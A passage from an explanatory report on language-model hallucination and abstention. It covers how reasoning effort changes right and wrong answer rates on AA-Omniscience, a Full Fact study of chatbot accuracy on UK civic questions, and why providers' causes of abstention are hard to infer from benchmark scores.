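| GPT-5 mini, high | 24.0% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

Turning reasoning on led Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 to answer more questions correctly and to decline more often. It also halved GPT-5.1's wrong answers.

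Raising the effort from a moderate level had a different effect on OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 gained about 6 right answers per hundred questions and 7 wrong ones, so the extra effort was worthwhile only if λ was below about 0.86. GPT-5 mini gained fewer than 2 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, which was worthwhile only if λ was below about 0.21. Carbon shows the same tendency on the new questions, with a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

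This may be because a model that thinks for longer is more likely to come up with a plausible answer and then find arguments for it. Feng and colleagues suspected something similar in mathematics. The AA-Omniscience results can't confirm this explanation, because they contain only the final answers.

The effect isn't universal. When Gemini 3 Pro went from low to high effort, its right answers rose from 47.1% to 55.9% and its wrong answers fell from 44.9% to 40.1%. Its hallucination rate still rose from 85% to 91%, because wrong answers fell proportionally less than the total number of questions it didn't get right, which includes those it declined. The share of wrong answers is therefore a better measure than the hallucination rate for comparing settings.

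Changing the reasoning effort can therefore change how readily a model abstains, even if the prompt and filter stay the same. A developer who chose a threshold at medium effort needs to test it again at high effort.

### Chatbots and everyday questions

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers about specialized subjects, but people also ask chatbots about rules and entitlements that change from year to year. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on such questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

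The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave outdated information as if it were current, and several described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Abstention would be a poor remedy for most of these errors. If someone asks what identification they need to vote, "in England you need this, and in Scotland the rules depend on the election" helps them more than "I don't know". The chatbot has most of the answer and needs to state where and when it applies. A checker that tests each claim against current documents could catch the missing condition if it treats the place and date as part of the claim.

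Asking a question several times could also catch the answers that changed from day to day, but not an outdated figure that the chatbot always repeats.

The study used 22 questions, so it is better evidence of which errors occur than of how often. None of its five criteria measures how often a chatbot declined to answer, so it can't show whether the chatbots that declined more often made fewer mistakes.

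### What produced the abstentions

Providers don't disclose what makes their models abstain, and the cause can't be inferred from benchmark scores. Argon leaves half of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer, which could be due to abstention training, an instruction in a hidden prompt, a checker that runs before the reply appears, or a combination of these.

The results show that released models can combine broad knowledge with few errors, but they aren't evidence that a generate-check-abstain loop is the cause. The cause matters to developers who build on the model, because they can replace a prompt or move a filter's threshold but can't undo training. A behavior that depends on the provider's prompt may disappear when a developer writes a different one.

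They also leave out the number of right answers withheld. Argon would perhaps have got almost all of the 50% of questions it declined wrong, or it may have been able to answer many of them. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini guess on the SimpleQA questions it had declined, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. If the same were true of Argon, it would be withholding about 5 right answers per hundred questions. If it withheld right answers as often as the running example's checker does, the number would be about 8.

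Testers could settle this with a second run in which the model must answer every question, as in the previous section. Suppose Argon then got 55% right and 45% wrong, and its original answers stayed the same. Its pass rates would be s = 48/55, or 87%, for right answers and f = 2.1/45, or about 5%, for wrong ones. With these two rates, testers could compare a released model directly with the checkers and training methods in the earlier sections, whatever makes it abstain.
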